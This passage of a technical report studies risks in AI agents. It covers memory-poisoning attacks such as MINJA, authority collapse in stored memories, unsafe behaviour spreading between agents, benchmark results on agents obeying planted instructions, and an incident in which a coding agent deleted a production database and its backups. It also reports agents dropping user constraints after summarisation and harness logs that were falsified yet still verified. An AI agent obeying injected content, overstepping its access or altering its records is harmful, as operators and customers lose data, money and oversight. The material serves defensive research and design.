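Many of the highest attack success rates in earlier research came from agents whose memory was nearly empty. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks succeed as often when the memory already contains genuine records. They used MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues in which an ordinary user poisons a shared memory only by asking the agent questions. Dong and colleagues had reported that MINJA placed its content in memory in over 95% of cases and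 produced wrong answers in over 70% on most datasets.

The new tests used an agent that answers questions about hospital records. The attacker tried to make it return one patient's data whenever staff asked about another. With an empty memory, 50 wordings of the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then put six genuine entries in the memory, two of them about the targeted patient. The success rate fell to about 6% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama.

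Retrieval explains most of the drop on GPT-4o-mini. The agent picked the three stored questions whose spelling was closest to the new one. The genuine questions matched better because they named only the patient under attack, while the planted ones also named the other patient. When the agent retrieved ten entries instead of three, the attack's success rate rose again to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. By then the memory held six genuine entries and about four planted ones, so the agent was reading nearly all of them.

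These results are a good reason not to treat a rate measured with an empty memory as a forecast, but they cover only one pair of patients and two small, older models. GhostWriter's entries were still retrieved in most sessions from a memory filled with a week of genuine events, and Pulipaka and colleagues also mixed planted memories with harmless ones. Both retrieved memories by meaning, so a false update about the right person can match as well as a true record.

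Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues argue that a hospital memory with millions of records would be much harder to poison. That is plausible if many of the records concern the same patient, but the total number of records matters less. A million notes about other suppliers would not protect the payments agent if the false note were the only one about this supplier's account.

### Harm without an attacker

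A memory entry can mislead an agent even when nobody planted it. Suppose one customer tells an airline's agent that she lives in Seattle, while a third-party report says the same about another customer, who has never confirmed it. The memory system may store an identical sentence for both: "The user lives in Seattle." Only the first customer's statement would justify updating a profile, but in a later session the agent can no longer distinguish the two entries by their source.

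*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes "authority collapse", in which the memory keeps a claim but loses the limits that its source placed on the claim's use. This can happen even when the claim is true. A report becomes a fact about the user, or an assistant's suggestion becomes the user's decision.

To measure it, they built 350 pairs of conversation histories, based mostly on airline and retail customer service. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it and in the other it came from a source that couldn't authorise the later action. They had seven models turn these histories into memories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems.

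Authority collapse occurred at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations of instructions and model. The remaining combination avoided it by saving none of the unauthorised claims. Although the problem was widespread, on average only 17.8% of the unauthorised claims ended up in memory with too much authority. Model averages ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the other claims were never saved. About two-thirds of the unauthorised claims that were saved had lost their limits.

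The researchers then gave seven models a memory without its limits and a request that depended on it. On average, the models took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases. This part of the test put the memory directly in the prompt, so the rate doesn't account for the chance that an agent would never save or retrieve it. The instructions were also adaptations, and complete memory products may do better or worse.

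Repeated rewriting can damage a memory even when every original entry is correct. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles in a small set without memory, but its accuracy fell sharply when it repeatedly condensed its experience into general lessons and consulted them. In several simulated environments, including a web shop, agents with this kind of memory improved briefly or levelled off before getting worse, and some ended up performing worse than agents with no memory.

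Other entries are correct when the agent saves them but out of date by the time it uses them. If a supplier really changes banks and the agent misses the notice, it will rely on its old note and send the next payment to an account the supplier no longer uses. There is little evidence on how often outdated notes cause harm. Torres and colleagues had to write their own test of everyday usefulness because the closest existing benchmarks didn't focus on information that changes, such as meeting times and contact details.

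One response to stale notes is to trust newer entries more. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues built a version of this into a defence that lowers an entry's trust score as it ages. For bank details, that rule would favour a false notice of a new account over the correct entry it replaces, because the false notice is always more recent.

### Spread through shared stores

When several agents share a memory, an entry can pass between them without any message. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) distinguishes the links agents use to send messages from the links that stored items create. One agent saves an item, another retrieves it, and the text enters the second agent's prompt even though the two have never communicated. An operator who monitors only the messages between agents would miss this.

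Files can carry content in the same way. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), agents carry ideas from one session to the next only in saved files, so an agent counts as infected only if its files contain both the idea and directions likely to make the agent pass it on when it next starts. Clearing the context between sessions would end an ordinary prompt injection, but it leaves those files in place.

An entry can also lead to copies within the same memory. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the original entry keeps returning, from propagation, in which later sessions add new entries with the same content. For example, if an agent follows a false preference, the record of that session may be saved as another example of it. The researchers tested five memory systems on 155 task sequences, each with one planted text, and found all five vulnerable to some degree.

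Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) compare the spread of unsafe behaviour among agents to an epidemic in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. Their main idea is that an agent that rarely starts doing something unsafe may still readily continue what another agent started. They tested this with 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a prohibited action. On normal tasks, the agents did so in 0% to 5% of cases, depending on the model set-up. The researchers then used a modified model to generate an unsafe job already under way and told the agents to continue it. The rate of harm rose to 40% to 95%.

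Asking directly for the same harmful result succeeded 5 to 45 percentage points less often. Agents that would refuse a request can evidently go along with it when it looks like established work. A stored note has a similar advantage because the agent reads it as something that it or a colleague has already settled.

The comparison is limited because Wu and colleagues passed on work in progress rather than memory entries, and tested one handover at a time, so they did not observe a self-sustaining outbreak. They also used only 20 scenarios, so a rate of 5% is a single case. They did find that agents may have more ways to exchange information than their operators intend. Under the default settings of the coding agent mini-SWE-agent, two supposedly separate test environments could pass data to each other over a shared network.

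An epidemic grows only if each case causes more than one new case on average. A shared memory can spread harm widely without meeting that condition, because one entry can reach every session that searches for it. For the payments company, the number of sessions that read the false note depends mainly on how many invoices the supplier sends before someone notices.

### The wrong bank account, stage by stage

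Suppose the false note came from a forged email, and the company runs a nightly job that merges and shortens the agent's notes.

| Stage | What happens | How it looks in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | On Monday, the agent opens an email saying that the supplier has changed banks | One email read, as in many sessions |
| Keeping | The agent saves a 25-word note saying that, according to an email, the supplier has a new account | One successful write, at the usual cost of a call |
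| Merging | The nightly job drops "according to an email" | Routine maintenance that makes one note slightly shorter |
| Retrieval | On Friday, another session reads the supplier's notes before paying | About 33 extra tokens, costing less than two hundredths of a cent |
| Action | The agent pays $40,000 to the account in the note | One payment for a genuine invoice |

The payments agent always reads a supplier's notes before it pays, so the company's set-up is closer to Hermes than to OpenClaw. The note's original wording might have prompted the agent to ask someone to confirm the new account, but after the nightly job merges the note, it reads like a fact that the company has already checked.

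An older note with the correct account number could still have helped, because the agent might have noticed the conflict and stopped. But if the agent had overwritten that note on Monday instead of adding a new one, it would have seen only the false number in Friday's session.

After the payment, the agent saves another note saying that it paid the invoice to the supplier's account, with the account number. The bank accepted the transfer, so this note seems to confirm the number. In its next session, the agent finds two notes that agree. If an employee then discovers the forged email and deletes Monday's note, Friday's note remains, and the agent can use it to pay the next invoice to the same account.

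## Ranking the changes an agent can make

The payments company could have known before Monday that a note about a bank account was among the most dangerous things its agent could write. To find this out, it needed to list everything the agent can change and rank the entries by how dangerous they are. The agent makes 120,000 model calls a day, so the company can ask a person to approve only the few most dangerous changes.

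### Tools and credentials

The list has to cover both tools and credentials, because tools determine what the model can ask for, while credentials, such as passwords or access tokens, determine what the outside system will accept. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for banks to describe each deployed agent, as a combination of model, harness, tools, credentials and environment, since the same product is a much smaller risk in a sandbox with read-only access than with live credentials. The paper also warns that a written policy may promise read-only access while the actual credential permits writing. In that case, the list should record what the credential permits.

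For each entry, the operator notes what state it can change and who or what reads that state afterwards. The invented company's list might start like this:

| Credential | Purpose | What else it can change | Who or what reads the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting login | Read invoices and mark them as paid | Supplier records, approval limits | Staff, later sessions |
| Bank token | Pay invoices | Standing orders | The bank, suppliers |
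| Mailbox password | Answer suppliers | Forwarding rules, old emails | Suppliers, staff, later sessions |
| Access to the memory directory | Keep notes on suppliers | Every other note | All later sessions |

The third column usually contains the surprises. Nobody at the company meant the agent to edit approval limits, the amounts above which the accounting system requires a person's approval. But the login allows it, and an agent with a general command tool might use the login directly.

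Agents that work together need a joint list of the changes they can make. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, a second builds a transaction and a third submits it. None of them could make the payment alone. The list also goes out of date. Hsu and colleagues would withdraw an earlier assessment after changes such as new access, a new way to delegate work, or a new model that could behave differently.

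### The PocketOS deletion

A deletion at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, shows the damage an agent can do with a credential that permits too much. On 24 April 2026, the company's coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and the backups with a single call to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some could not find records for people arriving to pick up their cars.

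The call succeeded, so the agent had access to a credential that could erase live customer data, which ordinary coding work rarely requires. The same call also deleted the backups. A backup makes a deletion reversible only if the credential that deletes the data can't also delete the backup. If PocketOS had listed this call beforehand with "restore from backup" as the remedy, it would have ranked the call far too low.

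How much data PocketOS permanently lost is unclear. Live Science relies on Crane's account of the damage and gives no figure for what the company later recovered. Even a full recovery would not justify a low rank, because an operator has to rank a call by the recovery it can count on in advance, and it can't count on the provider having another copy. Recovery would also have come too late for the customers who were already at rental desks without a booking.

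### What sets the rank

Ranking a change starts with whether anyone can undo it, who can, and how long that takes. Chen's insurance definition counts a change as reversible only if the agent can undo it alone. An operator can reasonably also count changes that its own staff can undo or that it can reverse using backups it has tested.

How soon someone notices the harm matters just as much. If they notice only after the change can no longer be undone, the operator should treat the change as permanent. Anyone at the payments company could delete the false note without loss between Monday and Friday, but the company might not notice the problem until the supplier complains about an unpaid invoice several weeks later. The company should therefore rank the note as a permanent change, even though it is easy to delete.

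Reach is the number of people, agents and systems that a change affects. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on insuring losses caused by agents, estimates reach from the affected files, services, records or outside parties. For the false note, counting readers is more informative than counting files, because the note affects only one file but every later session about that supplier will read it.

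Some changes also widen the agent's own powers, for example by raising its approval limit, giving it a new credential or creating another agent. Staff can reverse these changes later, but not what the agent did in the meantime.

An operator can combine the answers by taking the worst one. In an average, three reassuring answers could outweigh an alarming one, and most cheap but harmful changes look reassuring in some respect.

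### Two published scales

Xu and colleagues give each type of action an irreversibility value between 0 and 1. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes and grade them in words. The table compares the two approaches on selected changes.

| Change | Xu and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Read or search | 0.00 | Not applicable |
| Write to a version-controlled file | 0.10 | Semi-reversible, if it merges code |
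| Insert a database record, with rollback | 0.20 | Reversible, for internal records |
| Write to a file without version control | 0.60 | Reversible, for internal notes |
| Delete, with a way to restore | 0.70 | No class |
| Send an email | 0.80 | Hard to reverse |
| Complete a payment | 0.90 | Irreversible |
| Delete permanently | 1.00 | No class |
| Change permissions | No row | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
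| Create another agent | No row | Amplifying |
| Save a note to shared memory | No row | No class |

The two scales largely agree on emails and payments, but each omits some changes that the other covers. The first has no value for a permission change, and the second has no class for the PocketOS deletion.

Xu and colleagues set their values by rule, as defaults that an operator should override where backups, transaction logs or approvals change what is reversible. Hsu and colleagues published their classes in September 2026 as a working draft for comment. Neither scale is based on measurements of how often recovery fails. Both are useful for ranking changes, but the gaps between the numbers mean little, so an email at 0.80 is not four times as bad as a database record at 0.20.

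Xu and colleagues use the irreversibility value, *α*, in a risk score for each action:

*r* = *α*(*w*₁*σ*(*β*) + *w*₂*γ* + *w*₃*δ* + *w*₄*ε*)

Here *β* is the reach, which the function *σ* converts to a number below 1. The other terms are the uncertainty about the action (*γ*), its position in the task (*δ*), and how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss (*ε*). The weights add up to 1 and depend on the kind of work. In one example, a coding agent reads six files, edits a date parser, runs tests and then migrates a live database. The reads score 0, the edit scores 0.081 and the migration scores

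0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) ≈ 0.62.

The evidence for the score is modest. A second expert accepted 295 of 300 suggested labels for coding sessions without changes, which supports the general sorting but not the exact values. On 5,000 real coding sessions, the score predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.637, compared with 0.676 for a neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls. This test also measured whether coding tasks failed, not whether the agent caused lasting damage.

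Shared memory fits badly into both schemes. If the payments company keeps its notes as ordinary text files, the nearest value of *α* is 0.60, but if it puts the same files under version control, the value falls to 0.10. Because *α* multiplies everything else, the score for saving a note then can't exceed 0.10, however many sessions read the note. Version control makes the old text easy to restore, but it doesn't make anyone notice the error before Friday. In Hsu and colleagues' classification, a memory note most resembles a case note, which they grade as reversible.

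The term *ε* makes this worse. It carries half the weight in financial work, and Xu and colleagues lower it when a loss has several causes, as when one session leaves a false note and another acts on it days later. An insurer has good reason to care whether it can trace a loss to the agent. But an operator who borrows the formula should leave this term out, because the company loses $40,000 whether or not the loss can be traced.

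Reads graded zero can also be risky. Hsu and colleagues leave data leaks out of the grade for reads, but they record the sensitivity of the data separately. This is sensible because reading a customer file becomes dangerous mainly when the agent can also send its contents somewhere.

### Can the agent rank its own actions?

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a capable model would recognise a dangerous change without a list, using 13 models and 716 tasks in sandboxed software projects. Every task contained a hazard. In 289 tasks, the project's files or tool outputs held malicious instructions. In 186, there was no attacker, but a risky shortcut was available alongside a safe method. In the other 241, something in the project, such as a comment or a configuration file, showed that the requested action would be unsafe there.

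Each model attempted each task once, for a total of 9,308 runs:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 64.6% |
| Completed safely | 20.7% |
| Justified refusal | 2.2% |
| Failed, or refused although a safe method existed | 12.5% |

Hu and colleagues built a trap into every task, so the 64.6% doesn't describe everyday work. The low refusal rate is less worrying than how rarely the models completed a task safely, because the right response was usually to find the safe method. Counting the 233 unnecessary refusals as well would raise the refusal rate only to 4.7%.

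The tasks without an attacker matter most for ranking. Excluding runs where the model failed or refused unnecessarily, 68.3% of runs on those tasks were harmful. The figure was 82.5% for tasks where the project itself contained the warning. A note in a project file marking a database as live is therefore a poor substitute for a rank the harness enforces.

Some of these harmful verdicts were probably wrong. Fixed rules identified 4,198 of the 6,015 harmful runs, and a language model judged the rest. Hu and colleagues checked 360 of the model's decisions by hand and agreed with 350, but that check did not cover the rules. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later audited the scoring on their own runs while testing a system that approves commands. They found that the rules had counted a search for the text "scp" as running `scp`, a program that copies files to other machines.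 The rules had also treated listing scheduled jobs as installing one, and writing a script as running it.

When Wu and colleagues corrected these errors, the harmful rate for an agent without any approval system fell from 22.9% to 19.7%. Across nine set-ups, the correction lowered the rate by 1.0 to 3.2 percentage points. These runs used a newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and 682 of the 716 tasks, so they don't give a corrected version of the 64.6% figure. If the same proportion of the original harmful verdicts were false, that figure would be about 56%.

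DeepSeek-V3.2, which appears in both papers, caused harm in about 69% of all its runs in the original test and 52.7% in the later one. The scoring explains only part of that gap, because the tasks and set-up also differed. Newer models may be considerably safer, but a 19.7% rate is still much too high to let an agent judge its own actions unchecked. The model calls for the agent with that rate cost about 0.6 cents per task.

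Reading a command isn't always enough to rank it. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks for a clean rebuild of a project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project this deletes only the build folder, but in another, a different build file makes it delete the source code and its history.

A tool's arguments may not show what it will change, either. In one SABER task, the agent has to clear old files belonging to a project called web-preview. One tool moves that project's files into quarantine, but the agent has to read some notes first. A faster tool needs only the project's name, but it erases the shared cache of every project. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the first tool, while DeepSeek-R1 called the second with "web-preview" as its argument. Because that argument names only one project, an operator has to rank the tool by the code it runs.

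### Six tools of the payments agent

The invented company can now rank its tools. A tool is "low" if staff can still undo its change when the harm appears. It is "medium" if nobody can undo the change but the likely damage is small and limited to one party. It is "high" if a large loss could be permanent, or if the change affects many later sessions or widens the agent's powers. The prices assume an average call in the ten-cent session and a 5,000-token invoice.

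| Tool | Price of the call | Can anyone undo it? | Reach | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open an invoice | 1.9 cents | Nothing to undo | This session | None |
| Mark an invoice as paid | 0.9 cents | Staff can, even after the supplier complains | One invoice | Low |
| Email a supplier | 0.9 cents | No, staff can only send a correction | One supplier | Medium |
| Save a note to shared memory | 0.9 cents | Staff can, until a session acts on it | Every later session about that supplier | Low or High |
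| Pay an invoice | 0.9 cents | The bank might, if the company asks quickly | One payment of any size | High |
| Raise the approval limit | 0.9 cents | Staff can reset the limit, but not recover the payments | Every later payment | High |

The most expensive call is the only one that changes nothing outside the session.

The rank of a memory note depends on what the agent writes. If the agent wrongly writes that a supplier wants an order number on every payment, the note ranks Low, because the supplier just receives a reference it doesn't need. A note that gives an account number ranks High, because a later session may send money there. A note that a supplier's new bank details need no confirmation also ranks High, because it removes a check that might have caught a wrong account number. The agent writes all three notes with the same tool, at about the same cost.

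The safest default is to rank a tool by the worst thing its arguments allow, and to lower the rank only for arguments the harness can check reliably. A payment of less than $500 to an account the company has confirmed by phone could be Medium, because ordinary code can check both conditions. Notes are harder to check, because a rule that flags account numbers would miss "use the bank details in Monday's email", which contains no digits.

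The company can avoid some of this difficulty by storing account numbers only in the supplier records and having the payment tool read them from there. A false account number in the agent's notes would then no longer redirect a payment by itself. Every call to the tool that edits supplier records would rank High, but the agent rarely needs that tool.

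## Recording each change so that it can be checked

Moving account numbers into the supplier records helps only if those records are correct. When a payment goes to the wrong account, staff have to find out where the number came from and whose approval the payment relied on. An agent's usual logs seldom record either.

### What ordinary traces leave out

A trace is the log of one agent run, and typically holds the prompts, the tool calls and their results, token counts and timings. Shah and Kathrotia compared several tracing formats, including OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents, with the information an investigation needs. The formats record when a step happened, which component ran it and which tool call it belonged to. They have no fields for how far to trust the source of a text, what a summary left out, or how many times the agent has used an approval.

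At the payments company, Friday's trace would contain the false note but no link to Monday's email. The nightly job ran outside any agent session and might have left no trace.

Missing fields also weaken automatic checks. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, researchers replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor for rules that span several steps. Such a rule might require an approval before every payment. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, and the monitor's general-purpose rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. In another study, on failures in groups of agents, the best of three initial methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases.

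### A record for every transfer

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record whenever it moves state between the agent's context, session history, memory and environment, or hands work to another agent. They identify eight such transfers:

| Transfer | Example at the payments company | What the record adds to an ordinary trace |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent opens a supplier's email | Where the text came from and how far to trust it |
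| Context assembly | The harness loads instructions and notes into the prompt | Hashes of the instruction files and notes it loaded |
| Compaction | The harness summarises a long session | Which constraints and identifiers the summary kept or dropped |
| Memory write | The agent saves a note | The texts behind the note, and what the note may justify |
| Consolidation | The nightly job merges notes | Which old notes went into each new one |
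| Action | The agent pays an invoice | The approval, how often the agent has used it, and the origin of the inputs |
| Rollback | The harness returns a failed session to an earlier point | Which stores it restored, and which effects had already left the system |
| Delegation | The agent passes a query to a second agent | The permissions and trust labels that went with the task |

All eight use the same format, so that a program can follow a piece of content from one record to the next. For the false note, Monday's record might look like this:

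| Fields | Entry for the false note |
|---|---|
| Position in the log | Memory write, session 4127, step 6, Monday 10:14, plus the hash of the previous record |
| Who acted, and on what authority | The model, for the accounts team; no approval |
| Inputs | Email E88, its hash, and the label "outside source, untrusted" |
| Outputs | Note N310, its hash, and the label "untrusted", copied from the email |
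| Checks | The account number appears in E88 and in no other input |
| Snapshots | None, because only actions and rollbacks need them |

The label on the input is the only unusual thing in the record. It shows that a note that will direct payments is based entirely on an email from outside the company. Ding and colleagues define an item's provenance as the source, timestamp and transformation that produced it, and this record includes all three.

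The nightly job adds a record with N310 as an input and a merged note, N402, as an output. The merged text no longer contains "according to an email", but the harness has copied the label to N402. On Friday, the payment's record lists N402 among its inputs, so staff can trace the $40,000 back through both notes to the email. After paying, the agent saves a note that seems to confirm the account number, but staff can trace that note back to the same email.

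A genuine notice of a new account would produce the same record, because it also arrives by email from outside. The label therefore marks claims that someone should confirm, but doesn't indicate whether they are true.

Working out which inputs a note came from is harder than the example makes it look, because the model reads the whole prompt and the harness can't see which parts influenced the note. A cautious rule would give the note the lowest trust level of anything in the prompt. But the payments agent opens an outside invoice in most of its sessions, so the rule would mark most of its notes as untrusted and the label would stop being useful. Shah and Kathrotia suggest tracking the source of each claim separately. For an account number, ordinary code can do this by searching the session's inputs for the digits. The same search would often catch copying errors, since a number with two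 digits swapped would probably appear in none of the inputs.

The harness also has to assign the labels itself, because a forged email can include a line naming a verified supplier portal as its source. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single such line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by tying each text to the tool call that fetched it and ignoring any origin given in the text itself.

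A useful record of an approval also identifies exactly what was approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm which says that a person approves every external email. The agent's chat window logs a confirmation for one email, but the firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions, holds none for that recipient and attachment. The log shows only that the chat window recorded a click under somebody's account. Similarly, if an employee at the payments company approves "invoice 4417", that approval covers a payment to any account unless the record ties it to the amount and the account number.

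### Checks with and without a model

Ordinary code can check most of these records. It can compare hashes to see whether an instruction file has changed, search a summary for an invoice number that was in the original, or confirm that a helper agent received no permission its parent lacked. These checks take very little computing power, and hidden instructions in an email can't influence them.

Changes in meaning are harder to check, because a summary can keep every identifier and still lose a rule, for example by turning "never pay a new account without asking" into "take care with new accounts". Detecting this takes a model, which adds a call and gives an attacker something to manipulate. Shah and Kathrotia limit the risk by having a model list the user's constraints before the agent reads anything from outside. After each summary, a model checks whether every listed constraint is still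 there, and a fixed rule blocks or repairs the summary if one is missing. The harness also logs the checker's prompt and answer.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this check is needed. Summarisers kept only 17% of constraints on average in its test suite, ConPACT. In the main test, the researchers put one of 15 constraints at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens, had a summariser shorten the history, and asked a judge model whether the constraint was still there. Results varied widely. On longer histories, GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of constraints, depending on the type of conversation. Many of the histories were separate conversations joined together, which probably made the task harder. But on 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects, no summariser kept more than 28.6%.

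Wang and colleagues also tested what an agent does after losing a constraint. They asked it to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the harness summarised the conversation. After the summary, it responded to a message such as "continue" by deleting emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions in which the summary kept the instruction (8%).

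Newer models do better, but not reliably. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating. Each summary started from the one before, so omissions accumulated. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. For the two models with the largest contexts, summarising more often made no measurable difference to task scores, so an operator who watched only success rates would not have noticed the missing rules.

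Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. Of the 269 instructions they extracted, 81% survived the next summary, or about 75% according to a second judge model. Summaries lost only 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but about 36% of the instructions on how to work or what to leave alone, which would include a rule about asking before paying a new account. For an agent running on a recent model, 36% is probably a better estimate than the 83% loss in ConPACT, but it is still too high to rely on a summary to preserve a safety rule.

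Where the operator puts a rule also affects whether it survives summarising. The harness that Salle and colleagues used places each summary in a fresh context alongside the standing instructions, so a rule in those instructions stays, but one in the user's first message is lost if the summary omits it. The payments agent's sessions reach only about 29,000 tokens and would rarely need summarising, so its rules are safer than its notes, which the nightly job rewrites.

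Keeping the constraints in a separate list works well in tests. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and append any constraints it found to the summary. This preserved over 90% of the constraints, and a model given the resulting summary complied in 93% to 96% of cases. This step took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history.

### How many faults the records reveal

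Shah and Kathrotia built the whole scheme in Python and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless, including some with properly approved actions and clean rollbacks. The other half had injected faults from six families, with 20 runs each:

- outside text that contains instructions and a false statement of its source
- a summary that drops a user's constraint
- a memory merge that gives a claim more authority than its source had
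- an approval that the agent uses again after a rollback
- a rollback that leaves old state on the model server
- a helper agent that breaks the limits on its permissions or on untrusted data

| What the harness logs | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry traces of the agent's lifecycle | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
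| Transfer records, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The lifecycle traces caused so many false alarms because they held no lasting record of approvals, so properly approved actions looked suspicious.

The percentages are less precise than they look because they come from few runs. The checks without a model caught 110 of the 120 faults, and the ten they missed were all summaries that had lost a constraint in paraphrasing. Adding the model checks caught eight of those ten, but with so few cases, the true detection rate for such faults could plausibly be from about 50% to 94%. There were no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, which could mean 250 false alarms a day for a company with 10,000 daily sessions.

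A more serious weakness is that the same two people chose the faults and designed the fields that reveal them. A log that doesn't count how often an agent has used an approval will miss an approval used twice. The comparison confirms that ordinary logs lack the information to reveal these six kinds of fault and that the new code works as intended, but it can't show what share of real failures the records would catch. Measuring that would require testing agents doing real work, with faults chosen by someone who hadn't seen the fields. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that live workloads still need testing.

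Their results with some fields removed are more useful to an operator deciding what to record first. Without the links between inputs and outputs, the share of faulty runs that could be traced to the right step from the records fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. It fell to 65.0% without the approval and server-state fields, and to 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after a rewrite. This ranking depends on the mix of faults, and the test deliberately included each type equally often. For a company most worried about a bad note, the links would still be the first thing to add.

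### Storage and privacy

Writing the records is fast enough to be practical. In 20,000 timed trials, seven of the eight record types took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds to write. The eighth, compaction, took 81.6 microseconds because the code has to compare identifiers before and after the summary. These times exclude any checks that call a model. The records averaged 524 bytes.

If each of the payments company's 10,000 daily sessions involves 30 transfers, the company writes 300,000 records a day, or about 157 MB. The new text that the records point to takes up nearly 600 MB a day, at roughly four bytes per token. Agents that work from screenshots need far more storage, and a thousand transfers can take hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes.

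Privacy is the harder problem because the log gathers bank details and private emails in one place. Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing identifiers as keyed hashes, which depend on a secret key as well as the text. Someone could recover an account number from an ordinary hash by trying every possible number. Full texts go in an encrypted or access-controlled store. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives each event its own decryption key, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

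Tracing a note to its source requires keeping the source. Shah and Kathrotia would keep any part of a session that fed into memory for as long as the memory lasts, which conflicts with deleting personal data promptly. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) partly resolves this conflict by erasing the encrypted contents of old records but keeping the hashes and decisions, so the log can still be checked. The payments company could still prove that a payment drew on a particular email, but no one could read the email. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a similar method of erasure but don't claim that it satisfies European data-protection law.

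Article 12 of the EU AI Act will also require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. As Zhao points out, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, and whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use.

### Who writes the log

The harness has to write these records, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The agent also must not be able to change them. If the payments agent had access to the log folder, a hidden instruction in an email could get it to delete Monday's record.

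Hash chaining makes later changes visible. Each record *r*ᵢ gets a hash that also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Each record contains the hash of the previous one, except the first, which uses a fixed starting value. If someone edits record 500, its hash no longer matches the one in record 501. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a short program that recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the position of the first mismatch.

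Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A hash chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last event because no later event could expose them. Sealing events in batches of 100 revealed those changes too. But neither method revealed a second, internally consistent version of the log, which someone who controls the whole store can create by recomputing every hash. Detecting such a version requires a copy of a recent hash stored where the operator can't alter it. The researchers used a public blockchain, at a projected $2.30 per 100,000 events, but consider write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits.

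A hash chain proves only that nobody has changed the records since the harness wrote them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness, then made the harness write false records. It left out a model reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14, and the chain still passed verification in all 28. Gaps also occur without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, its records lacked tool calls that the model had made.

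Comparing records with a second log exposed alterations much more reliably than careful reading did. When Claude Sonnet 5 read the records, it flagged 49% of those that Dai and colleagues had altered in one place and 5% of the unaltered ones. The researchers also recorded the traffic between harness and model from outside the harness. Comparing the two accounts exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. This is stronger evidence than the 240-run test because they fixed the rules before those runs, although they too made the alterations themselves.

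None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. The payments company does have an independent record, its bank statement. Zhao recommends comparing such records with the log in both directions, to find payments missing from the log and logged payments that never happened. The wrong $40,000 payment would pass this comparison because both records would show the same account, so the provenance fields have to show what was wrong with it.

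Changes that bypass the recording code are the largest remaining gap. An agent with a general command tool could edit a note directly in the memory folder, and the harness would record a command but no memory write. Shah and Kathrotia list such side channels as an open problem, along with attackers who flood the log with events. For the memory folder, the company can narrow the gap by hashing every note each night and comparing the hashes with the latest records. A note whose hash matches no record was changed without a logged memory write.

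## Stopping a harmful change before it takes effect

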